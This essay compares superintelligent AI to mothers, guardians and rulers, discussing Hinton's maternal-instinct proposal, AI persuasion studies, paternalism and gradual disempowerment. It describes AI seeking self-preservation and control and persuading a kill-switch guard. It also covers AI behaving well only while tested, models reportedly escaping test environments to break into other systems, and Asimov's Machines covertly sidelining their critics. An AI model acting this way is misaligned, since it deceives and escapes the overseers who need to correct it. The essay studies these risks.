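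In this picture, people influence the machines mainly through how they raise them. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, a blog post that borrows Moravec's title, treats designing such machines as the old problem of raising good people and forming good societies from them. It quotes David Brin, who hopes that many machine minds will hold one another to account under civil rules. The futurist Michael Anissimov objected that machines might not care about being invited to join society, since people respond to such gestures only because their ancestors evolved in groups for millions of years. The post replies that machines would join for the great advantages civilisation offers them, whether or not they felt grateful. But that argument holds only while people have something the machines need, and Vinge had already doubted that this would last.

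In the version of the comparison that has become common since 2023, people are the children and machines are the parents. Machines are the stronger party in both versions. In Moravec's, the human parents' task ends once the machines grow up, but in the newer version the machines may have to look after people indefinitely.

### Hinton's three-year-olds and his AI mothers

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has done most to spread the newer comparison of people with children. His work on neural networks won him a Turing Award in 2018 and a Nobel Prize in physics in 2024. He left Google in May 2023 and began to warn that AI might take control from people. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports a talk from the week he left, in which Hinton said that much smarter machines would manipulate people without their noticing. He compared people to a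 two-year-old who gets to choose between the peas and the cauliflower an adult offers him, but doesn't realise that he could refuse both.

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton warned that AI might control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy, as Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. MacDailyNews' *‘Godfather of AI’ warns artificial general intelligence may arrive years sooner* (2025) reports that he also asked his audience to imagine being in charge of a playground of three-year-olds and working for them. An adult in that position would soon find ways around the children. Hinton was criticising technology companies that expect a superintelligence to remain an obedient assistant.

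He proposed that builders give AI "maternal instincts" instead. He explained his reasons most fully that December in an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He argued that an agent that can set its own subgoals will want to stay in existence, since it can't achieve anything otherwise, and will want more control, because control helps with almost every goal. If it is much more intelligent than people, it will be able to take control whenever it wants. A kill switch won't help, because the machine can persuade whoever guards the switch that, if they used it, the electricity would fail and the world would starve. He concluded that builders must make a machine that doesn't want to take over.

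Hinton says the only case he knows of in which a much less intelligent being controls a much more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. She can't bear the sound of its crying, her hormones reward her for comforting it, and she cares about it. He says most mothers would refuse to switch off these instincts even if they could, because the baby would suffer. Similarly, a machine that cared about people more than about itself would be able to rewrite its own code but would keep the part that made it care.

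The last step repeats Bostrom's argument about stable values, and it also assumes that the machine has settled goals to protect. Hinton says only that *most* mothers would refuse. He expects the other AI mothers to restrain any that turn against people, much as Brin expected machine minds to hold one another to account. That works if the caring machines are at least as powerful as the rogue one and notice in time.

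Hinton has kept to the proposal since. At a conference in Toronto in 2026, he stated on a slide that AI should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential", according to the technology site BetaKit. He called it the best he could do so far. On 20 October 2026 he presented it again at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. The newspaper ABC Color reported him as saying that a mother might long to sleep while her baby cries but would not want to lose her instincts if losing them would harm the baby.

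In the same talk, Hinton described a problem that affects his plan, which he called the "Volkswagen effect" after the company that rigged its cars to pass emissions tests. An AI system that notices it is being tested may behave well until the test is over, so its builders could wrongly conclude that it has maternal instincts. Hinton had already admitted in Las Vegas that he didn't know how to build those instincts in.

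### Li's objection

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and old friend of Hinton's, told CNN the day after his 2025 proposal that it was "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said nobody should ever choose to give up their dignity. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, thought it wiser for people and AI to form cooperative relationships than to try to instil human values in the machines.

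Li and Hinton shared a panel at the same conference a year later. According to Egan's *Godfather of AI*, Li criticised both "doomerism" and utopian talk, and called AI a powerful tool that does harm in the wrong hands. Hinton answered that there could be problems unless people worried now, and that companies with money in AI have an interest in saying it won't go rogue. He agreed that nobody really knows what AI will be like in ten years.

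That July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. This made "tool" a less fitting word for AI, since tools don't act on their own. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought that the models had no wish to cheat and were just trying to complete their goals. If so, the incidents are better support for Hinton's claim that AI will be hard to confine than for his claim that it will seek power.

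Li could be right about what people should refuse to give up, even if Hinton is right that they won't be able to keep it. In that case the best course would be not to build a superintelligence at all, and Hinton has called for a ban on developing one. He expects people to build it anyway because AI is so useful, and a motherly AI is his plan for that case.

### How well AI persuades adults

Hinton's arguments about the sweets and the kill switch both depend on AI being able to persuade people. In December 2025 he thought AI was almost as good at persuading as people are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI models against people who persuade for a living or as a sport in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They published their results in June 2026 and surveyed the participants again in September.

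They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points agreement shifted compared with that group.

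| Human persuaders | How many | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research beforehand, and the best persuader in each expert group won £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

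In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The study suggests that adults are easier to persuade than they might like to think, though not as easy as toddlers. The AI seems to have won by writing more. It sent replies of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. An adult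 who persuades a child with sweets uses something he knows about the child, but a very long list of claims can persuade someone the speaker hardly knows.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither was either side's effect on donations. This is somewhat reassuring about elections, though the study did not test what happens when people talk to a persuasive AI every day. The fading does not make a kill switch safer, because the AI would need to persuade the guard only once.

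The speed limit is more useful there, because a guard who reads only short, slow messages removes the advantage that mattered most in this study. But even at that speed, the AI was about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. It was not a superintelligence, and a stronger machine might need far fewer words to be as persuasive.

### What a baby's cry controls

A baby can get its mother's attention by crying, but she decides what it needs, and she may move the family to another country without consulting it. If people could influence a superintelligence only in this way, it would notice when they were unhappy and do what it thought best.

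Hinton says that the baby controls the mother, but by his own account evolution is mostly responsible for that control. In his plan, people take the place of evolution while they build the machine, because they can decide what it will care about. Once it is running, they take the place of the baby. They would therefore shape history almost entirely through the machine's design, just as they would through the terms of the treaty if states deliberately handed over their weapons.

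Evolution also had far more attempts than the builders of a superintelligence might get. It shaped parental care over millions of generations, and each failure killed some young animals rather than the whole species. Parental care still goes wrong. Reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed their own eggs out of the nest, partly because its rapid calls sound like a whole brood.

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has a related plan to build fixed goals into machines as the equivalent of instincts. According to The Decoder, he observes that parental instincts also lead people, as a side effect, to protect helpless or cute animals of other species. This is encouraging, since people would be another species to a machine. But breeders have also given pugs such flat, babyish faces that many struggle to breathe. A machine whose care depended on smiles might keep people smiling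 in ways that did them no good.

Several critics doubt the maternal instinct itself. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, points out that many mothers feel no immediate bond with a new baby, and that research often finds the bond develops over time. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, objects that Hinton relies on a dated idea of motherhood when people need governance and accountability from AI.

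If mothers learn to care, that may be good news for engineers, because current AI systems acquire nearly all their behaviour through training. The criticism is a stronger objection to Hinton's claim that a mother's care is unconditional. In the early nineteenth century, parents left thousands of babies a year at the foundling hospital in Paris, often because they were poor or unmarried. Hinton acknowledged in Las Vegas that social pressure supports the instinct. Relatives, neighbours and the police watch parents, which they can do because they are about as capable as the parents. People couldn't watch a machine mother in that way, so they would have to depend on other machines to do it.

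Harrison Dupré also objects that people need not choose between dominating AI and becoming its babies. Adults already depend on doctors, pilots and judges who know much more than they do about medicine, flying and law. Hinton could correctly answer that the difference in ability is small in all these cases. But adults under a superior AI would be more like airline passengers than babies in another respect, because a passenger who can't fly a plane still chooses where to go.

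### Children who never grow up

Parents normally aim to make themselves unnecessary. They hold a child's hand at the kerb, then watch from the gate, and one day let her cross the road alone. Hinton's babies don't get that far. When he explains why a machine would go on caring, he mentions mothers of disabled children who will never be as clever as their mothers, and who want them to do the best they can all the same. So he is really comparing people with lifelong dependants. (People who enlarged their own minds, as Kurzweil hopes, might grow up after all.)

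Treating someone as a child is paternalism, which means overriding or limiting a person's choice for their own good. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that society may never do this to a competent adult by force. He allowed that others may stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the man knows the danger and still wants to cross, Mill thought others should generally let him.

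Mill made an exception to his principle of liberty for children, and he thought the principle applied only once people could be improved by "free and equal discussion". People who meet this threshold keep their liberty even if others are cleverer, so a professor who is cleverer than her plumber has no authority over his diet. Like Hanson's threshold for understanding, Mill's does not rise when someone cleverer arrives, and his exception for children would therefore not extend to adults living alongside a superintelligence.

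Mill applied the threshold badly. He put whole peoples below it and defended despotism over them if it aimed at their improvement. Indians were plainly capable of discussion, but Mill had worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. People who declare others to be children often gain by it, and a machine that wanted more control would have the same motive.

One of Mill's reasons for liberty would also lose force. He thought that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, but a machine that had observed her for thirty years might predict better than she could whether she would enjoy a new job. Two of his other reasons would hold even if the machine were right more often than she was. He believed that judgement grows stronger only with use, and that a person's own way of living is best for her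 partly because it is her own.

English law applies a threshold of this kind to each decision separately. In 1993 a patient at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg. He had schizophrenia and believed he had been a famous doctor. A judge found that he understood the treatment, believed what the doctors told him about it and could weigh the risks. Although the surgeon knew far more medicine, the judge left the decision to the patient and forbade the hospital to amputate without his consent.

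Adults might fail this test for some of a superintelligence's proposals if no explanation could make them understand what they were agreeing to. Unlike a baby, they would still pass it when deciding where to live, whom to marry and whether to have an operation.

Immanuel Kant's essay *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) deals with adults who could decide for themselves but don't. He defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another person's guidance, and called it self-incurred when the cause is a lack of courage rather than of understanding. He wrote that it is comfortable to rely on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a doctor for choosing a diet. He added that guardians encourage this dependence by warning people that it is dangerous to walk alone, although people would learn to walk after a few falls.

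A baby is not to blame for its immaturity, but adults who handed their ordinary decisions to a machine mother would be immature in the sense Kant thought blameworthy. After some years they might really become unable to decide, like the transport office that can no longer draw up a timetable. Kant assumed, though, that people under guardians can learn to think for themselves. If some decisions really are beyond human understanding, leaving them to the machine is no more cowardly than leaving a plane's landing to the pilot.

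In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until she is old enough to use them. A four-year-old can't choose a profession, but parents who never let her learn to read violate her right to choose one as an adult. This would give a machine guardian a strong reason to avoid lock-in, since making humanity's current values permanent would take away choices that wiser people might want to make later.

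But a trust like this needs a date when the child comes of age. If people never catch up with the machine, it could always decide that they were not quite ready. Adults can also already exercise most of their rights, rather than having them held in trust. They can vote, change their religion and refuse surgery, and a guardian who promised to keep these rights safe for the future would be taking them away.

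Adults have also had time to form values. When a mother refuses her son sweets for dinner, she overrides a passing impulse. If a machine moved a woman of sixty off her farm because the valley floods, it would override a choice she had thought about for years, which was to accept the risk rather than leave. The machine may be right about the flooding, but she has already worked out what matters to her.

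### Ants and board games

The computer scientist Conitzer considers a much wider gap in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He supposes that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and asks what success would look like in terms of the ants' own concepts. He answers with seven short "memoirs" by humans who serve the ants.

In the first, people build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so they are helpless when the colonies start to die. In the second, people may act as they like, and killing anteaters gives them deep satisfaction. To have anteaters to kill, they breed them on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants couldn't have forbidden this beforehand, because they have no concept of a farm.

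Each later memoir removes one fault and introduces another:

- People may study freely, but they still only do the old tasks for the ants, so they identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it.
- People may only give information, but nobody can explain infection to an ant.
- People may take only actions that ants would recognise, such as turning an infected ant away from the nest. An antifungal is forbidden, and many colonies collapse.
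- The ant hill is sacred and people may change anything else. They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it, while the ants stay on Earth and never learn what a planet is.
- A council of people works out what ants would want if they understood everything people understand, and it decides that some of them would like to travel at nearly the speed of light.

The last is close to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant.

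Hinton's comparison of a superintelligence to a mother makes this problem easy to miss. A baby needs milk, warmth, sleep and company, and any competent mother knows this, so once she cares, little else needs to be specified. A superintelligence that cared just as much about people might have options that no human concept fits, and it could care about people without knowing which of those options they would choose.

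Conitzer assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would exceed people as far as people exceed ants, so the comparison is not evidence that such a gap will exist. Ants also have no general language, which Hanson thinks makes the difference. Conitzer takes seriously the possibility that people could follow a superintelligence's reasoning with enough effort and help, but he sees little reason to be confident of it. He notes that physicists still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. He suspects that many researchers who say they are preparing for superintelligence have a more modest machine in mind, one that might be dangerous because it is fast or very good at engineering, without exceeding people by as much as people exceed ants.

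Other comparisons concern how the stronger party behaves. *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide* (Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues, 2016) lists games that adults play with children, experts with novices and people with animals. Adults play peek-a-boo with children for fun and Candy Land to teach them, but they also tickle a child who wants them to stop. With animals, people throw sticks for dogs, watch birds and hold bullfights. The researchers concluded that a superintelligence that liked games of domination would be a serious danger to humanity.

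The list shows that a gap in ability doesn't determine treatment, since humans keep hamsters as pets but hunt foxes. It doesn't show how likely each kind of treatment would be, because a machine might not enjoy games. A four-year-old can beat an adult at Candy Land, a children's board game, because the cards decide every move and neither player makes any choices. A superintelligence could give people an equal chance in the same way.

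At Starmus, Hinton questioned the link between intelligence and rights. People don't grant chickens rights, he said, because they think they are more intelligent than chickens. If that is a good reason, people will have no complaint when they are no longer the most intelligent. The comparison with chickens is a useful warning about that principle but, like Vinge's rabbits, a poor guide to how a machine that people designed would behave.

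### Whether intelligence forms a single ladder

Comparisons with ants, chickens, toddlers and adults suggest a ranking by intelligence, with superintelligence just above adult humans. The philosopher Shannon Vallor rejects this ranking. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) describes asking Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, how a machine without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. She thinks even the most ordinary person does far more than the most powerful AI system, and that the word "superhuman" makes people forget what they value about being human.

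The educational researcher Stephen Downes replied on downes.ca that pointing to the limits of today's AI is a straw man, since a silicon machine might one day perform any computation that a brain does. That answers Vallor's point about abilities, but she also believes that AI systems feel nothing. Hinton told Zhao that he thinks they are already conscious. If Vallor is right, a machine could behave like a mother without caring about anyone as a mother does. It would be odd to call that love, but people might be just as safe with the machine, because their safety depends on how reliably it acts.

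Others have argued against the ladder more directly. The New Atlantis takes up Kevin Kelly's phrase "mythical ladder" and gives the example of dogs, which people usually rank below chimpanzees but which read human voices and gestures in ways chimpanzees can't. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define general intelligence much as Hutter does, but argue that any single score depends on how much weight each kind of goal and environment gets, and they see no non-arbitrary way to set those weights. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others.

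However, a mind that is better than another at every task ranks higher no matter how the tasks are weighted. The definition of superintelligence comes close to this, since it covers *practically* every intellectual task. So the objection doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible, but it does apply to machines with a mixed record, which are the only kind that exist so far, and to the few exceptions that "practically" allows. One exception might be knowing what a human life is like from the inside. Conitzer considers a machine far beyond people in everything except that.

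Such exceptions affect how much authority a machine could claim. A mother decides almost everything for a baby because she is better than the baby at almost everything. A machine that was better than people at some things but not others would be more like a surgeon, who may know exactly what will happen to a patient's leg but still has to ask whether the patient wants it amputated.

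## From 2025: what people would still decide after AI takes over

After an AI takeover, people would keep only the decisions that the AI left to them or could not make without them, because no court would have power over it. A surgeon, by contrast, has to get a patient's consent before amputating, partly because a court can stop her if she doesn't. The decisions left to people could still matter a good deal. People might still run their private lives, including whom they marry, what they believe and where they live. They might set collective goals, such as how much of a country to leave as forest. They might also keep the power to take authority back by dismissing the AI or switching it off. Having one of these powers would not guarantee the others, so a woman could be free to marry whom she likes but have no say in how much forest to keep.

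### After a seizure

If a machine seizes power, people immediately lose the ability to take authority back, since a system they could dismiss would not have seized much. They also lose any collective goals that compete with the machine's. Private life might survive better than one would expect. Conquerors have often wanted land and taxes and taken little interest in marriage. When the East India Company reorganised the courts of Bengal in 1772, it left marriage and inheritance to Hindu and Muslim law. A machine that wanted power stations would have even less reason to interfere in whom people marry.

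People would have that freedom only as long as the machine allowed it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could interfere whenever he liked. Private choices also depend on resources. A couple may be free to have a fourth child but unable to feed the child if the machine has covered the farmland with solar panels.

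### Benevolent rule in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict"

People who hand over control deliberately can set terms, so they could in principle keep any of these powers. Isaac Asimov imagined a very favourable case in a June 1950 story set in 2052, in which four supercomputers called Machines manage the world economy, one in each region. Human executives carry out the Machines' instructions, and an elected World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, holds the highest office.

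Byerley is worried because the Machines have begun to make small mistakes. A steel company has produced too much, and a canal in Mexico is behind schedule. He finds that the mistakes have hurt people connected with the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes the Machines. He concludes that its members are disobeying instructions in order to discredit the Machines, and he wants to suppress the Society.

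The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the mistakes are deliberate. The Machines know that some executives disobey, and they allow for it in the next set of instructions. They must not let humanity come to harm, and they have worked out that humanity would suffer without them. So they protect themselves by making their opponents lose a little money or a good job.

Nearly everyone in the story keeps a private life, and the executives still sign the orders, but people no longer set the collective goals. Calvin doesn't know what the Machines are aiming at, and she thinks they keep it secret because knowing might upset people. People can still formally take authority back, but anyone who organises to do so soon ends up in a less important job.

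When Byerley is horrified, Calvin answers that humanity never controlled its own future, which always depended on economic and natural forces. She is right that nobody controlled the harvests, but engineers facing a drought could still decide how to plan a reservoir. People could gradually learn to overcome those forces, whereas the Machines study the people who resist and adjust to what they do.

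Nobody in the story can check Calvin's explanation, either. If she were wrong, and the Machines' opponents were simply bad managers, Byerley might see the same reports. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, Stock, a biophysicist who does not believe the doomsday scenarios, imagines an AI that gets people to serve it by letting them think it was their own idea. It has them build power stations and chip factories, put monitors everywhere and hand over control of their weapons. He then points out that people are already doing all this.

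The list is less sinister than it looks, since companies would build chip factories for profit without encouragement from a machine. But they would build the same factories if a machine did encourage them, so the factories can't show which explanation is right. People who wanted to set conditions for handing over power would therefore need to require evidence, such as a record of the machine's reasons that someone else could read and test.

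### A city budget

Suppose a city brings in a system to help with its budget. On questions that experience eventually answers, such as whether a road repair will last ten years, the system has been right 80% of the time and the council 60%. The council could keep very different roles:

| The council's role | Who drafts the budget | What happens if the council does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | The council, using the system's forecasts | The city has no new budget |
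| Consenting | The system | Last year's budget continues |
| Vetoing | The system | The new budget takes effect |
| Being consulted | The system | The new budget takes effect, as it would if the council objected |

Whoever drafts a proposal has a great advantage over those who can only consent to it, as the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978. Suppose last year's budget gave the libraries £2 million, the council would like to give them £10 million, and the system prefers £17 million. If the council can only accept the system's proposal or keep last year's figure, it will freely vote for £17 million, because 17 is closer to 10 than 2 is.

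To use a veto, somebody has to notice the problem and organise a majority before the deadline. The veto also becomes hard to justify. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the system is right 80% of the time and the council 60%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree 44% of the time, and the system will be right in about 73% of those disagreements. If the council vetoed every forecast it disagreed with, accuracy would fall from 80% to 60%. Councillors who care about results will therefore stop using the veto, except when they have information the system lacks, and after ten years few of them will be able to use it well.

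Residents whom the system only consults may influence it more than a council that never uses its veto, if the system chooses to take their answers seriously.

The 80% also applies only to forecasts. Whether the city should have more libraries or more swimming lessons depends on what its residents want, and nobody can score the system's answer until they have said what that is. The obvious arrangement is for the council to choose the aims and the system to work out the means, but this is hard to keep to because people often discover their aims when they see what they would have to give up. A council that asked for the fewest possible road deaths might get a city centre without cars, and only then realise how much it cared about the shops.

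Finally, if the council wants to cancel the contract, it needs the legal right to do so, records that people can read, and some officials who still know how to write a budget.

### Whether better decisions give a right to rule

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of when one party may direct another. In his view, an authority is normally legitimate for you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following its directives than by working things out yourself. A hiker who wants to get down a mountain alive does better to follow the guide than her own sense of direction. But the guide's authority depends on her reasons, so his skill would not entitle him to lead her up a more beautiful mountain instead.

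Raz adds that the directive should replace the hiker's own judgement about the route rather than be weighed alongside it. The city's figures show why, since a council that relies on its own judgement whenever it disagrees with the system loses the whole benefit of the better forecaster. Raz's account therefore gives the council a good reason to follow the system on forecasts.

This falls well short of a right to rule. Authority of this kind extends only as far as the advantage that justifies it, so a system that is good at forecasting road repairs gains no authority over schools. It also varies from person to person, because an expert on medicines has less reason than other people to defer to the government about them. Raz also excludes matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as choosing a friend. A city's aims are at least partly such a matter, since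 residents have reason to want a city that reflects their own choices.

Raz left open whether a clearly wrong directive still binds people, but he pointed out that a clear mistake need not be a large one. In his example, someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number. Anyone can see at a glance that the total is wrong, though it may be off by only a tiny amount. A total that is off by several thousand may look fine until someone redoes the whole sum. A council could catch a superintelligence's clear mistakes, but the large ones might take more checking than any council could do.

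In a 2006 article, Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. An objection by the philosopher John Danaher makes this requirement a serious problem for machines. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that public decisions lose legitimacy if the people bound by them can't take part in them or understand them. Sometimes the obstacle is secrecy, which a law could remove. Danaher worries more about systems too complicated for anyone to follow, because publishing their code would not help. If a resident asked why the city closed her library, she could get a complete and honest answer that no human could understand.

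Most residents can't follow the present budget either, and few borrowers understand the models a central bank uses to set interest rates. But some people do understand them and argue about them in public, and everyone else can see whose predictions come true. If other machines could follow the system's reasoning but people couldn't, residents would have to judge the system by its results alone. That may be enough for potholes, which anyone can see, but it isn't enough for a plan whose benefits arrive in sixty years.

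Danaher considered whether people could refuse to use such systems, which would mean giving up their better results, or adapt to them, for example by enhancing their own minds. He thought neither was likely to work without sacrificing other things people value.

People can therefore have a reason to obey a machine on a particular question for as long as it makes good decisions about it. If nobody could check or remove the machine, people might still be expected to obey it after that reason had gone. So even on Raz's account, which is unusually friendly to experts, a legitimate machine would have to leave people some way to take its authority back.

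### Gradual disempowerment

Under gradual delegation, people formally keep all these rights. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could still lose their influence, even if no AI system seeks power and AI capabilities never jump suddenly.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people make them do so, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. Another reason, less visible but in their view possibly more important, is that no economy or state has ever been able to work without people. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies supply coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because companies need their work. If AI did the work, wages would disappear, and companies would have less reason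 to make things for people.

States depend on people in much the same way. A government that lives on taxes from workers wants them healthy and educated. One that relies on human soldiers can't be sure they will fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Human officials can apply a cruel rule gently. AI systems could generate the revenue and do the work of the soldiers and officials. People could still vote, but a government that ignored the result would no longer have to fear a strike or a mutiny.

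Even culture has depended on people. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful beliefs could become. AI systems could keep such a belief going without any human believers.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the process. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officials may fall behind its rivals. Students stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives employers another reason to use machines. In a simplified model the researchers present, wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete, so the early years could look like a success.

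Fixing one institution can put more strain on another. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, for example, people can afford coffee again, but they rely for that income on a state that no longer needs them.

The researchers distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever and their private lives could flourish, but their share of influence shrinks. The researchers compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, many of which now produce more elaborate art and reach more people than before, but have little power within modern states. Under absolute disempowerment, AI activities outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities, and private life suffers too.

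*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A transport office that can no longer write a timetable could hire and train planners again within a few years. It might not be able to do so if the buses, the training colleges and the payroll all ran on the same AI system.

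### Whether people would let it happen

The best historical evidence for the mechanism comes from rentier states, whose governments get their money from oil or similar sources rather than from taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how this can make governments less responsive to their citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), repeats the argument but also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent a great deal of oil money on their citizens. The Saudi case fits relative disempowerment much better, since citizens are fairly comfortable but can't vote the government out.

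Norway is a counterexample. It has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably in part because it had a strong parliament and strong unions before it found the oil. This suggests that people should secure their rights before the state starts getting its money from elsewhere. *Position* similarly urges governments to pass a token tax while they still have a reason to care about workers. However, a state funded by a token tax would depend on AI for its revenue, so the tax could replace people's incomes without restoring their influence.

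Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory. Most no longer work and none serve in the army, but their votes seem to be enough to make politicians in many democracies afraid to upset them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes count only because officials and soldiers respect them, and that those officials and soldiers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. So the example shows that people can keep political power without economic power, but only inside institutions that other people still run.

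The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes the most general criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. As he reads them, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, though people have usually fought over new technologies and changed their course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

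Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity". A rumour that a sound bank will fail can ruin it, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, people who believed that machines were about to replace them might cause an upheaval before any machine was able to replace them.

Kulveit and colleagues did ask whether people would notice and resist. They answered that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that people who resisted would lose to competitors who didn't. Jedlička is right that this isn't inevitable, but his argument doesn't show that the opposition would win, and the opposition's chances get worse with time. For example, a strike stops hurting an employer once machines can do the strikers' jobs.

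### What people do with AI they can still switch off

All the evidence on how people delegate to AI concerns systems that they can still switch off. It can't show how a machine would govern, but it provides some evidence of whether people keep their skills and judgement when they are free to delegate.

The most encouraging evidence comes from the board game Go. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while the program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. If those ratings are comparable, the best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600. Players kept playing and began to study with such programs, and their play improved.

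Researchers measure this by comparing a player's move with the move a superhuman program would make. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) tested the measure on nearly a million moves and found an average gap of 3.43 for players who won and 3.88 for players who lost. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of this research, reports that the quality of human moves was fairly stable until a free program appeared in early 2017. Move quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with the largest gains among young players. Players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly.

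They were doing more than memorising. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that human decisions also became more original, and that the improvement remained after the researchers excluded every move that matched the program's choice.

But tournament rules forbid players to consult a program during a game, so they can learn from one beforehand but have to choose their own moves. Few offices have a similar rule against consulting AI while making a decision.

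*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning questions of the kind that invite a quick wrong answer. For example, if five machines make five toys in five minutes, many people say a hundred machines need a hundred minutes to make a hundred toys, but they need only five. Some participants could ask a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Those with access consulted it more than half the time. In the first experiment, they were right 25 percentage points more often than people without a chatbot when it was right, and 15 points less often when it was wrong.

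They also became more confident, even when they had accepted a wrong answer from the AI. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that they accepted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, though accounts differ on the second figure. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback at most weakened the effect.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender," which sounds worse than it is. If their two figures held for any mixture of right and wrong answers, people would gain from having the chatbot as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. Like the council, they do better on average by deferring, but they lose the ability to notice when they shouldn't.

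In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found signs that people delegate personal questions to AI more than technical ones. They used an AI classifier to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

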